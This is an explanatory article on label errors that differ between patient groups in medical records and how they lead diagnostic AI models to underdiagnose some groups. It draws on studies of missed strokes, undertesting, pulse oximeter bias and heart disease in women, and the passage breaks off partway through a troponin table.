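# Label errors that differ between patient groups, and how they lead clinical AI to underdiagnose

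## Labels, label errors and the measurement of underdiagnosis

Diagnostic AI models use data such as X-rays, electrocardiograms or health records to estimate whether a patient has a disease. Developers build most of them by supervised learning. They gather data on many past patients, give each patient a label (a recorded answer of "disease" or "no disease"), and use an algorithm to adjust the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

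Labels can be wrong more often for some patients than for others. Heart disease is the standard example. If doctors miss it more often in women than in men, a model trained on their records may miss it in women too. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review from October 2026, traced 19% of its coded bias instances to labels and annotations. In the fairness literature it covered, the review found no validated way to correct wrong labels already in the training data.

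### How a record becomes a label

Suppose a hospital wants a model that predicts heart failure. Chen, Pierson and colleagues (2021) explain in *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* that its developers need examples of patients with and without heart failure. They divide these examples into a training set and a test set. On the training set, the algorithm repeatedly compares the model's output with the label, computes a penalty for the difference (the loss) and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce it. The developers then run the finished model on the test set, which contains only new patients, and count how often its output matches the label.

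Training and testing both rely solely on the label to indicate whether a patient has heart failure. If the training and test labels share an error, a model that reproduces it is scored as correct. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) call systematic label errors undetectable when the test set shares them, in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*.

How accurately a label reflects a patient's true disease status depends on how it was produced. For a diagnosis to be recorded correctly, a patient has to seek care, a clinician has to suspect the disease and order the right test, and someone has to read the test correctly and enter the result. Medical labels usually come from the end of this process, as diagnosis codes, phrases in clinical notes, or findings that software has extracted from radiologists' reports. Developers treat these labels as ground truth, but *Bias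 in medical AI*, a 2024 review, notes that a diagnosis reflects one provider's subjective decision. Hospitals designed the underlying records for documentation, scheduling and billing, according to *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, a 2022 paper, and Chen and colleagues add that facilities have incentives to under-report some outcomes and over-report others.

When a step in the chain fails, the diagnosis is usually missing from the record, and a developer who turns records into labels counts a missing entry as "no disease". So a recorded diagnosis is better evidence of disease than a missing one is of health. Guo, Morse and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes*, compared diagnosis codes with laboratory results for seven conditions that a blood test can establish, including anaemia and high potassium. The data covered about 244,000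 admissions to a children's hospital in Toronto and to Stanford's paediatric and adult hospitals. On average, codes were present in 20% of the admissions in which the laboratory result showed the condition, and absent in 98% of those in which it did not.

Part of that gap is harmless, since a doctor may see no reason to code a slightly abnormal reading. But the Toronto hospital had 810 admissions with severely high potassium and only 38 with any code for high potassium. Stanford's children's hospital had 588 and 353, respectively. Differences in test results did not explain the difference in coding.

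Guo and colleagues could count the missed cases only because they had laboratory results to compare with the codes. Such a comparison needs a reference standard, the best available determination of true disease status, such as a laboratory result, a structured interview or a review by an expert panel. The measured share of cases recorded also depends on what counts as a record of the disease. *Can the Use of Bayesian Analysis Methods Correct for Incompleteness*, a 2020 paper, tabulates several such comparisons for anxiety. Among 816 Dutch patients, general practitioners' records identified 16.5% of the cases that a diagnostic interview had confirmed. In 15 American clinics, where the researchers counted treatment for anxiety as recognition, the figure was 59%.

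Some labels are proxies rather than diagnoses. A proxy label is a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters. Chen and colleagues describe a model that used future health care costs as a proxy for health need, which led to racial disparities in who received a place on a care-management programme.

### Label noise and label bias

Label noise is any disagreement between labels and true disease status. Label bias is label noise whose rate or direction differs systematically between groups of patients. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) uses the term similarly, for systematic label noise in a subgroup. Petersen and colleagues use it for any noise that is not completely random within a group. Purely random errors that are twice as common in women as in men are therefore label bias under the definition used here, but not under theirs.

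For missed disease the natural measure is the miss rate, written ρ: the share of a group's true cases that the records list as disease-free. In symbols, for a group g,

ρ(g) = P(label is "no disease" | disease present, group g).

A full description needs a second rate, the share of healthy patients whom the records list as sick. Theorists usually require the two rates to sum to less than one. If they sum to one, the label carries no information about the disease, and if they sum to more than one, healthy patients are more likely than sick patients to be labeled sick. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) imposes this condition for every combination of patient features, which is stricter than imposing it on average. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, calls label noise one-sided when errors occur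 in only one direction. Pure underdiagnosis is one-sided because the records list some sick patients as healthy but no healthy patients as sick.

It matters what label errors depend on, as well as how common they are. Random noise affects patients regardless of their group or features, and data-entry slips come close to this. At a Dublin maternity hospital, staff recorded gestational diabetes (diabetes that develops during pregnancy) by choosing one entry from a drop-down list. Germaine, O'Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records*, compared those entries with a database in which the diabetes team logged laboratory-confirmed cases. Of 3,952 confirmed cases, 564 (14.3%) lacked the entry. These omissions are random noise if staff simply forgot now and then, though the comparison does not establish that they fell evenly on all women. Frénay and Kabán (2014),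 in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, reserve the strictest sense of "random" for errors that are independent even of the true class. The hospital's errors are certainly not random in that sense, because only 2.3% of women without a confirmed diagnosis had the entry by mistake.

The error rate of group-dependent noise depends only on true disease status and group. Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, study classifiers under this assumption. Missed strokes in Florida's emergency departments are a clinical example. Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, found that physicians there were roughly twice as likely to miss a stroke in Black patients as in other patients, mostly because they tested Black patients less often. The misses could be counted because later evidence shows whether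 a patient had a stroke, even when the first diagnosis was wrong. Labels drawn from the first diagnoses would have a higher ρ for Black patients. The pure group-dependent model assumes that strokes are equally likely to be missed in all Black patients who have them, whatever their symptoms, which is surely a simplification.

Under instance-dependent noise, the error rate also varies with the patient's own features. Heart attacks are a likely example. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022) presents suggestive evidence that physicians give too much weight to salient signs such as chest pain. If so, a patient who has a heart attack without chest pain is less likely to be tested, and so less likely to get the label. Even if women and men with identical symptoms had identical miss rates, the two groups' overall rates would differ if one group more often lacked chest pain.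 Chen and colleagues note that women can show different symptoms of acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and unstable angina) and receive delayed care as a result. A single ρ for women would then be an average over patients with very different chances of being missed.

Nobody knows in general which of these patterns is most common in clinical data. Frénay and Kabán observed in 2014 that few real datasets had their mislabelled cases identified, so most experimenters added errors artificially. Many still do. Tjandra and Wiens (2023), in *Leveraging an Alignment Set in Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise*, treated the labels of an intensive-care dataset as correct and injected their own errors, a limitation they acknowledge. Injecting errors lets researchers know exactly which labels are wrong, but the errors follow whatever pattern the researchers chose, and a method that copes with that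 pattern may fail on the errors that clinicians actually make.

### Clinical and algorithmic underdiagnosis

"Underdiagnosis" has two meanings in this literature. Clinical underdiagnosis occurs when clinicians fail to diagnose disease that is present. Algorithmic underdiagnosis occurs when a model classifies a sick patient as healthy. Clinical underdiagnosis puts wrong labels into the data, which can cause algorithmic underdiagnosis, but a model can also miss sick patients for other reasons. Petersen and colleagues mention groups with too few patients in the training data, and breast tissue that obscures part of a chest X-ray.

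*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, a 2021 study, reported that models trained on large public X-ray collections underdiagnosed female and Black patients, among others. In such collections, software generates the labels from radiologists' reports. A patient whose disease the radiologist overlooked would therefore ordinarily count as healthy when the model's output is compared with the labels.

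### Measuring a model's errors

A small invented example is enough to define the usual metrics. Suppose a model gives each of 2,000 patients a risk score of either 40% or 2.5% and flags those who score 40% as sick, and that every patient's true disease status is known.

| | Sick women | Healthy women | Sick men | Healthy men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score 40%) | 60 | 90 | 80 | 120 |
| Not flagged (score 2.5%) | 40 | 810 | 20 | 780 |
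| Total | 100 | 900 | 100 | 900 |

Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of sick patients whom the model flags as sick. It is 60% for women and 80% for men. The false negative rate is one minus sensitivity, or 40% for women and 20% for men, and it directly measures algorithmic underdiagnosis. The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom the model flags as sick, which is 10% for women (90 of 900) and 13.3% for men (120 of 900).

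A fairness audit compares such error rates between groups. Equalized odds requires both sensitivity and the false positive rate to be the same in every group, and this model fails both conditions. Wang and colleagues also discuss a weaker requirement, under which only sensitivity must be equal.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For women, the sick patient scores higher with probability 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54, and the two tie with probability 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.42. The AUROC is 0.54 + 0.42 / 2 = 0.75, and the same calculation for men gives 0.83. AUROC measures how well the model ranks patients and ignores where the developer sets the cut-off for a flag, so a high value can hide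 low sensitivity, as Chen and colleagues warn.

Calibration is the agreement between risk scores and actual risk. Of the patients who score 40%, 40% are sick in both groups (60 of 150 women and 80 of 200 men). A score of 2.5% is also accurate for men, since 20 of the 800 men with that score are sick, but it understates women's risk by almost half, since 40 of the 850 women with that score (4.7%) are sick.

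In practice, auditors seldom know patients' true disease status, so they use the labels instead. Measured performance can then change with the labels even when the model stays the same. Germaine and colleagues tested one model against validated labels and then against the hospital's own records. Its AUROC barely changed (0.817 and 0.814), but its average precision, which summarises the share of flagged patients who are really sick across all cut-offs, fell from 0.450 to 0.395.

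### An illustrative population

In an example with invented figures, 1,000 of 10,000 women and 1,000 of 10,000 men have a disease. The records list 30% of the women's cases and 5% of the men's as disease-free, and they never list a healthy person as sick.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Miss rate ρ | 30% | 5% |
| Cases recorded as disease-free | 300 | 50 |
| Cases recorded as disease | 700 | 950 |
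| True prevalence | 10% | 10% |
| Recorded prevalence | 7% | 9.5% |

With errors in this direction only, recorded prevalence equals true prevalence multiplied by 1 − ρ. Someone with only the records would conclude that the disease is about a quarter less common in women (7% against 9.5%). The records would show the same figures if clinicians missed nobody and women really did have less disease. Because a difference between groups may be real or may come from the labelling, Petersen and colleagues regard label biases as fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data.

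Only 350 of the 20,000 labels are wrong, so more than 98% of all labels are correct, and even among women 97% are. A check of overall label accuracy would therefore show little sign of a problem, although the labels miss three in ten sick women.

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) injects errors of the same form into medical images by relabelling a random 25% of one group's positive cases as negative. Because the cases are chosen at random within the group, the noise is group-dependent. In the illustrative population, the 300 missed women could equally be those with atypical symptoms. The noise would then be instance-dependent, but every number in the table would stay the same.

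## How medical labels come to be wrong more often for some groups

A label can go wrong at any step between a patient's illness and the developer's dataset. The table lists seven ways this can happen. Researchers have measured a difference between groups for some of these, while for the rest the difference is inferred from how care, coding or images work.

| Route | Usual error | Evidence of a group difference |
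|---|---|---|
| A clinician misses the disease | Sick patient labelled healthy | Measured for some diseases, such as stroke by race |
| Nobody tests the patient | Sick patient labelled healthy | Measured for testing rates by race; presumed for the labels |
| A code or rule stands in for the diagnosis | Mostly sick patients labelled healthy | Mostly presumed |
| Software extracts the label from text | Either direction | Measured, most clearly by age |
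| A device misreads the patient | Low oxygen labelled normal | Measured by race |
| A proxy replaces the diagnosis | Illness understated | Measured by race, for one algorithm |
| An annotator misreads the image | Either direction | Small in one chest X-ray comparison; presumed for darker skin |

### Missed diagnoses

When a clinician misdiagnoses a sick patient, the record contains another diagnosis or none. The patient is then wrongly labelled as not having the real disease, and may also be wrongly labelled as having a different one. For example, if a clinician mistakes a stroke for a migraine, the data omit the stroke and include a migraine that the patient didn't have.

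Researchers can measure a group difference in missed diagnoses only if the correct diagnosis becomes known later, as it did with the missed strokes in Florida, or if someone re-examines the patients. A diagnosis can also be missed because a test wasn't done, which was the main reason for the racial difference in Florida.

### Patients whom nobody tests

Many datasets take their labels from test results. Sepsis is a common example. Its definition often depends on laboratory tests, so untested patients are labeled negative. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) describes how labeling untested patients as negative can turn unequal testing into label bias.

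The problem begins when clinicians order a test at different rates in two groups. Developers then have results only for the patients who got the test. They often count everyone else as negative, because a model trained only on tested patients might not apply to the rest. Any untested patients who are sick are therefore labeled healthy. A model trained on these labels can learn to give similar patients low risk scores, and clinicians who act on the scores will order even fewer tests for them.

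Chang and colleagues call any difference in overall testing rates disparate censorship. It need not produce label errors, since one group may simply be healthier. Undertesting is a narrower idea: one group gets fewer tests than another at the same level of risk. Even that affects the labels only if some of the untested patients are sick. If the test is always accurate, as the paper assumes, a group's miss rate is

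ρ(g) = P(not tested | disease present, group g).

The researchers then simulated patients, so they knew everyone's true disease status. Each patient belonged to one of two equal groups and had ten numerical features. A formula combined the features into a score, and patients with a score of at least 5 had the disease. In one group, all of these patients got a test. In the other, the researchers raised the threshold for testing in steps from 5 to 7, and patients below it got a test only with a small fixed probability. Sick patients without a test received negative labels. The researchers trained a support vector machine (a standard type of classifier) on 2,000 patients and evaluated it against the true disease status of 20,000 new ones. They repeated this 100 times for each setting.

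In the first experiment, the two groups had different distributions of features, and the undertested group was the one with more disease.

| AUROC against true disease status | No sick patients missed | Strictest testing threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk group, fully tested | 0.983 | 0.850 |
| Higher-risk group, undertested | 0.990 | 0.900 |
| Gap | 0.007 | 0.050 |

The gap grew, but the model performed worse for the fully tested group, which was at lower risk. A likely reason is that both groups shared one model, and most sick patients in the lower-risk group had scores just above 5, where the other group's missing labels were concentrated. Label errors in one group can therefore harm patients in another.

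Measuring AUROC within each group also misses part of the damage. The researchers calculated how often the model ranked a sick patient from one group above a healthy patient from the other, then repeated the calculation with the groups reversed. The difference between the two rose from 0.039 to 0.166. When they undertested the lower-risk group instead, the gap in ordinary AUROC stayed at or below about 0.01, because that group had few sick patients to miss.

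A second experiment gave the groups the same distribution of features but let the features that drive disease differ between them, as heart attack symptoms may differ between women and men. With the same drivers and no missed cases, the AUROC gap was 0.002. Missed cases alone raised it to 0.143. The largest difference in drivers raised it to 0.134 even when every label was correct. With both, the gap was 0.266, about double the gap from drivers alone, and this time the undertested group had the worse results.

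In theory, the gap from missed cases alone should vanish with enough data. If clinicians test patients more often as risk rises, the labels still rank patients correctly, and AUROC measures only ranking. But clinicians tested few patients between the two thresholds, so 2,000 training patients gave the model little to learn from. Even if the model ranked patients correctly, its scores could still be too low for the undertested group.

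The same paper compared testing rates in MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of records from a Boston hospital, across about 338,000 admissions of White patients and 80,000 of Black patients. Clinicians ordered a basic metabolic panel in 71.3% of the White patients' admissions and 63.7% of the Black patients'. They ordered blood cultures, which help to diagnose serious infections, in 15.2% and 13.0%, respectively. These comparisons do not adjust for differences in age or illness.

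Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues made that adjustment in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (2024), using emergency visits to the Boston hospital and the University of Michigan's hospital. They paired visits by Black and White patients of the same age and sex, with the same main complaint and triage score. In Boston, the gap in blood count testing shrank from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7. White patients still received slightly more blood counts, metabolic panels and blood cultures at both hospitals. The rate of troponin testing, which detects heart muscle damage, was about two percentage points higher in Black patients. If untested patients in both groups were equally likely to have heart damage, a label based on troponin might miss more of it in White patients.

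Neither set of hospital figures gives a miss rate, because neither shows how many untested patients were sick. The triage score may also be biased, although the matched results were similar without the score.

Poor insurance probably also contributes to label errors at this step, because patients who cannot afford care have fewer chances to be tested. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These have little to do with stroke, but they identify people who use a lot of health care. If strokes are recorded partly because patients see doctors more often, poorly insured patients will more often be wrongly labelled as having no disease. This is an inference from access to care, not a measured difference in label errors. A later section covers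 training methods for data that include untested patients.

### Codes and rules that stand in for a diagnosis

Even when clinicians recognise a condition, the billing codes may omit it. Goodman-Meza, Martinello and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs*, examined discharge summaries for 859 patients of an infectious diseases service in Sydney. A reviewer found 149 people who injected drugs. No single code exists for injecting drug use, so researchers combine codes for related conditions. The most sensitive combination, hepatitis C with a substance use disorder, identified 31.5% of the 149.

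A low capture rate becomes label bias when coding habits differ between patient groups or between the hospitals they attend. If one group mostly went to a hospital that rarely used the code for a condition, as Toronto's did with high potassium, a larger share of that group's cases would go uncoded, even if every hospital coded all its patients the same way. For most conditions, such a difference between groups is still presumed rather than shown.

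Some diagnostic rules treat groups differently by design. In a common lung test, the patient blows into a tube and software compares the volume with the value expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. Older formulas also used race and predicted smaller volumes for Black patients, so the same reading could count as reduced in a White patient and normal in a Black patient. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* describes lung disease as disproportionately undiagnosed in Black patients, and reports that an American Thoracic Society panel rejected the use of race in 2023. A dataset labeled with the older formulas would keep their thresholds. Whether a particular "normal" label is wrong depends on whether the patient has lung disease, which a formula alone cannot determine.

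### Labels that software extracts from text

Reading hundreds of thousands of reports by hand is expensive, so developers often use software instead. The software can miss a finding that a report mentions, or record one that the report rules out.

*Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools* (2024) compared four such tools, including GPT-4 and the rule-based program CheXpert, with the judgement of three radiologists who read the same chest X-ray reports. Overall accuracy ranged from 83% to 94% across tools and datasets. Error rates differed by age for almost every tool. Three had their highest error rates in patients over 80, averaging 15.8%, while GPT-4's error rate peaked at 8.3% in patients aged 60 to 80. Older patients' reports may simply mention more findings, giving the software more chances to make errors.

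Results also differed by age in the Sydney study. Goodman-Meza and colleagues gave the discharge summaries to Llama 3.3, an open-weight language model from Meta. It identified 88.4% of the people under 52 who injected drugs, but only 53.6% of those aged 52 or over. The older group had only 28 cases, and the 95% confidence interval for its figure is wide (33% to 71%), but it does not overlap with the younger group's. Sensitivity was similar for women (85.4%) and men (80.2%), and no lower for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients than for others.

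The model almost never labelled someone as injecting drugs when the reviewer had not, so nearly all its errors were missed cases. Of the 27 people it missed, 17 had injected in the past but not currently, and the summaries often mentioned past injecting only indirectly. If older patients were more likely to have stopped injecting, that could explain part of the age gap.

Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues (2025) provide indirect evidence on race in *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI*. They trained chest X-ray models on two sets of labels for the same 243,331 images, one from CheXpert and one from a language model. They measured fairness as the difference in false positive rates between groups. The models were predicting "no finding", so a false positive would be a patient with a finding whom the model calls clear. For a conventional model, switching to the language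 model's labels cut the gap between Black and White patients from 7.1 to 5.4 percentage points. Gaps by sex fell by about a quarter on average, and gaps by age by 35% to 46%. Khosravi and colleagues think the new labels were probably more accurate. The smaller gaps would fit with CheXpert making more errors in some groups, but the experiment didn't measure the labels' error rates.

Language models are not always fairer than older methods. Thakkar, Silverman and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative analysis of large language models versus traditional information extraction methods*, fine-tuned two small Llama models to find COVID-19 symptoms in clinical notes, but an older rule-based program generally performed better across patient groups. Model size may matter. In *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, a large Llama model was equally precise for men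 and women, while smaller ones varied more between racial groups, some of which had very few patients. These models are well behind those of late 2026, so the gaps may have changed.

Restrictions on data access can prevent researchers from comparing label accuracy between groups. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* could not make this comparison because the data's controllers did not allow documents to be linked to patients. It also cites evidence that the language of clinical notes varies with patients' race and ethnicity. A tool could therefore read every note correctly and still produce biased labels. Comparing its labels with those of a human who read the same notes reveals only reading errors, because both count a disease as absent if the clinician never recorded it.

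### Devices that misread some patients

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates the oxygen in the blood from how the blood absorbs red and infrared light. Skin pigment also affects the light, and the device tends to read too high in patients with darker skin. If a dataset defines low oxygen by the oximeter's reading, it will label some patients who have low oxygen as normal.

The reference standard for measuring blood oxygen is a sample of arterial blood. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for clinicians, summarises a 2020 study in the New England Journal of Medicine in which Sjoding and colleagues compared pulse oximeter readings with arterial samples. Among patients whose oximeter showed an oxygen saturation of 92% to 96%, the blood sample showed less than 88% in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of White patients. Doctors call this hidden shortage of oxygen occult hypoxaemia.

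Later studies in other settings found differences in the same direction, though usually smaller. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* reports occult hypoxaemia in 9.6% of paired readings from Black children and 5.8% of those from White children. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* includes an intensive-care study of 26,603 patients, in which the rates were 3.6% for White patients, 6.2% for Black patients and 6.6% for Asian and American Indian patients. A systematic review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, concluded that rates for Asian, Latino and Indigenous patients probably fall between those for White and Black patients. It found too little evidence to draw firm conclusions about harm to patients.

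Checking a pulse oximeter once against a blood sample does not eliminate the racial difference in its errors. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found that, in American veterans' hospitals, even when a recent oximeter reading had closely matched a blood sample, a later normal reading was more likely to miss low blood oxygen in Black patients than in White patients.

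None of these percentages is the miss rate ρ, the share of patients with low oxygen whose reading looked safe. The 11.7% is the share of patients with a safe-looking reading who had low oxygen. Calculating ρ also requires the number of patients whose low oxygen the device detected. The studies cover only patients from whom clinicians took arterial blood, and they generally group patients by recorded race rather than measured skin colour. But they compare a device with a reference standard in each group, which makes this one of the best-measured routes.

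### Proxies for illness

A proxy label can be recorded accurately and still misrepresent the patient. The standard example is the care-management model mentioned earlier, which predicted costs instead of need. Obermeyer and colleagues studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). Sicker people usually cost more, but costs also depend on whether people seek and receive care. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick White patients, so the model gave them lower risk scores.

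The study's main estimate, cited in *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, is that correcting the bias would raise Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Obermeyer and colleagues also built a corrected version of the algorithm that was fairer and more accurate, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. They cautioned that they had studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The same reasoning should apply to poorly insured patients, who may also spend less on care than their illness warrants, but the estimate covers only race.

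Researchers can replace a bad proxy when the data contain a better measure of illness. Chang and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that this remedy works less well for untested patients. These patients' labels already refer to the right disease, but their test results are missing.

### Images that annotators find harder to read

Some labels come from experts who record what they see in an image. If the disease is harder to see in one group, experts may miss it more often in that group, even if they do not know which group the patient belongs to.

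Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Mitigation*, looked for differences in label noise between patient groups, using chest X-rays that eight radiologists had each read. For each image, they calculated the share of radiologists who disagreed with the majority. This share averaged 9.6% for women and 9.3% for men, 10.0% for patients over about 70 and 8.8% for younger ones, and 9.6% for White patients and 8.7% for Asian patients. They concluded that label noise was probably not a major cause of their models' performance gaps.

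The data are too limited to support that conclusion. The comparison by race covered 276 White and 51 Asian patients but no Black patients, although the models' largest gaps were by race. Agreement among the eight radiologists also doesn't show that they were right, since all eight can miss the same faint shadow. And the labels in the large training set were extracted by software from other radiologists' reports, so they could contain errors that this panel would not have made.

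Redness is harder to see on darker skin, so annotators working from photographs may miss inflammation there more often. This argument rests only on how the images look. For lesions that doctors biopsy, comparing annotators' labels with the laboratory results would give a miss rate for each skin tone group.

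## Is heart disease in women missed more often in medical records?

Machine-learning papers often state as a fact that clinicians underdiagnose heart disease in women. Tjandra and Wiens use this claim as an example of label errors that affect some patients more than others. Favaro (2026), in *Why heart attacks in women are often missed in Canadian emergency rooms*, links the underdiagnosis to diagnostic standards based mostly on data from men. Applied to labels, the claim means that the miss rate ρ is higher for women than for men. Most of the clinical research instead measures other things, such as doctors' confidence, the speed of diagnosis or the number of tests.

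### Experiments with invented patients

Machine-learning papers cite a 2009 experiment by Maserejian and colleagues, in which physicians assessed filmed patients with symptoms of coronary heart disease (narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart). In experiments of this kind, actors who differ in sex, age, race and social class perform the same script, so differences in symptoms cannot explain differences in diagnosis. The physicians were least confident in their diagnoses of middle-aged women, whether the diagnosis was heart disease or something else. Maserejian and colleagues concluded that the combination of sex and age misled physicians, particularly towards mental health diagnoses.

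The result is much narrower than the claim it is supposed to support, because it concerns physicians' confidence and applies to middle-aged women rather than women in general. An unsure physician might order more tests or fewer, so the experiment cannot show whether the diagnosis is missing from real women's records.

*Is certainty more important than diagnosis for understanding race and gender disparities?* reports a similar pattern among 128 generalist physicians. On a scale from 0 to 100, their certainty averaged 57.9 for filmed patients with coronary heart disease and 74.0 for those with depression. For heart disease, they were least certain when the patient was Black or a younger woman.

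In some experiments with written cases, physicians diagnosed heart disease much less often in women than in men. Cardiovascular Business' *Heart disease in women often misdiagnosed as stress* describes two studies with 87 internists and 143 family physicians. Each physician read about a 47-year-old man or a 56-year-old woman, ages at which the two have the same risk of coronary heart disease. In half the cases, the patient had also recently been through a stressful event and seemed anxious. In those cases, physicians diagnosed heart disease in 15% of the women and 56% of the men, and referred 30% of the women and 62% of the men to a cardiologist.

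Guethoff, Kraft and colleagues (2024), in *Females at a Clear Disadvantage with Postoperative Myocardial Infarction Symptoms*, gave German surgeons an online case about a 62-year-old smoker with high blood pressure and obesity who was in pain after an operation. The case had two versions, which differed only in the patient's sex. When first asked what went through their minds, 55.6% of surgeons with the male patient (75 of 135) named a heart attack, against 32.0% of those with the female patient (16 of 50). After later questions added symptoms that pointed more clearly to the heart, the share who had named a heart attack rose to 85.7% for the man and 80.4% for the woman, a difference small enough to be chance.

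When asked for the next step, 94% of surgeons chose to investigate the man and 76% chose to investigate the woman. The rest chose reassurance. The questionnaire gave surgeons the later symptoms whatever they answered, but a real surgeon who reassures a patient and leaves may not learn of them in time. The final figures may therefore be less relevant to labels than they seem, even though codes usually record how a work-up ended.

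The two groups of respondents may also have differed in more than the patient they read about. The software assigned the two versions equally, but 13.9% of those who received the man's case began it, compared with 7.1% of those who received the woman's. About 80% of the respondents were women, because Guethoff and colleagues recruited partly through a network of female surgeons. Female surgeons named a heart attack more often than male surgeons did, so a typical group of German surgeons might have named it less often.

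### First and final diagnoses

*Impact of initial hospital diagnosis on mortality for acute myocardial infarction* (Wu, Gale and Hall, 2018) used the national heart attack registry for England and Wales to compare the first and final diagnoses of 564,412 patients who left hospital with a diagnosis of heart attack between 2004 and 2013. The two diagnoses differed for 168,534 patients (29.9%).

The British Heart Foundation, which part-funded the study, publicised the comparison by sex in a news item, *Women are 50% more likely than men to be given incorrect diagnosis*. Women were 59% more likely than men to get a wrong first diagnosis for a STEMI, a heart attack in which a coronary artery is totally blocked, and 41% more likely for an NSTEMI, in which the blockage is partial. The 50% in the headline combines the two types and comes from an analysis that the researchers had not published. One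 of the researchers repeated the 50% figure to a parliamentary group, according to the University of Leeds, and Al Hamid, Beckett and colleagues (2024) state it as background fact in *Gender Bias in Diagnosis, Prevention, and Treatment of Cardiovascular Diseases*.

These percentages almost certainly describe odds rather than chances. GetDoc's *One in three heart attack cases ‘misdiagnosed’* reports the same result from the men's side, with 37% lower odds of a wrong first diagnosis for a STEMI and 29% lower odds for an NSTEMI. Dividing 1 by 0.63 gives 1.59, and dividing 1 by 0.71 gives 1.41, which match the charity's figures. Odds and chances are close when an event is rare, as wrong first diagnoses were for STEMI. Wrong first diagnoses were common for NSTEMI, where the charity's figures imply that nearly half of patients began with a different diagnosis. If the share among men was 45%, 41%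 higher odds would put the share among women at 54%, which is only about a fifth higher.

Age may explain part of the remaining difference. Older patients more often received a wrong first diagnosis, and women in the registry were older. *Sex differences in quality indicator attainment for myocardial infarction*, which used the same registry over a similar period, gives median ages of 76.7 for women and 67.1 for men.

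Roughly 50,000 of the 168,534 changed diagnoses were between two types of heart attack, STEMI and NSTEMI, so they would not affect a label that only distinguishes "heart attack" from "no heart attack". About 14% of NSTEMI patients were first diagnosed with STEMI, and 2% of STEMI patients were first diagnosed with NSTEMI. The other changed diagnoses began as chest pain of uncertain cause or as another condition, such as pancreatitis.

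The study also cannot be used to estimate ρ for finished records, because it included only patients with a final diagnosis of heart attack and so left out those whose heart attacks nobody ever recognised. Wu and colleagues measured delays in diagnosis. These delays matter to patients, since those with a wrong first diagnosis had about a 70% higher risk of death after 30 days, but all of these patients would have correct labels in a dataset built from final diagnoses.

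### Testing

Al Hamid and colleagues reviewed 19 studies and concluded that women with possible cardiovascular disease received fewer diagnostic tests than men, including electrocardiograms, exercise tests and coronary angiography (X-ray imaging of the heart's arteries). In the England and Wales registry, 24.2% of women with an NSTEMI had timely angiography, compared with 36.7% of men. A missing angiogram could affect a label that a developer needs the images to assign, such as "blocked coronary artery", but it could not remove the NSTEMI diagnosis, which these women already had.

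It is hard to tell from a lower testing rate whether disease was missed. *Implementation and impact analysis of a transitional care pathway* followed patients in one hospital programme who were referred from the emergency department to a cardiology clinic. In the first 120 days, 28.6% of the women and 44.3% of the men had further heart tests. Within 30 days, 16.9% of the women and 6.8% of the men returned to hospital.

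Missed disease in women could explain these results, but staff gave another explanation. Some emergency physicians had told patients to expect more tests. At the clinic, men more often insisted on them, even when guidelines did not call for any, and the researchers suspected that women returned because they had not had a test they expected. If so, men were tested too much, and the women's labels may have been no worse than the men's. The study was also too small to measure the testing gap precisely (95% confidence interval, 1 to 29 percentage points).

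### A shared troponin threshold

The strongest evidence for a higher miss rate in women comes from the blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Under the guidelines, a result is abnormal if it is above the 99th percentile for healthy people. A patient with an abnormal result has had a heart attack if there are also symptoms or signs that the heart muscle isn't getting enough blood. Healthy men have more troponin than healthy women. On one widely used test, the 99th percentile is 34 nanograms per litre for men, 16 for women and 26 for both sexes together. If a laboratory uses 26 for everyone, it will report a woman's level of 20 as normal, though it is high for a woman, and a man's level of 30 as abnormal, though it is within the normal range for men.

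In *High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women*, Shah, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) measured the effect on 504 women and 622 men with suspected heart attacks in Edinburgh. The hospital's older test was too imprecise at low concentrations for the limit to be set at the 99th percentile, so the limit was 50 for both sexes. The researchers ran a newer, high-sensitivity test on the same patients without showing the treating doctors the results. Two cardiologists then reviewed and classified each patient under three sets of limits. The table shows the number of type 1 heart attacks, the classic kind, which starts in a coronary artery.

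| Test and limit (nanograms per litre) | Women with a heart attack | Men with a heart attack |
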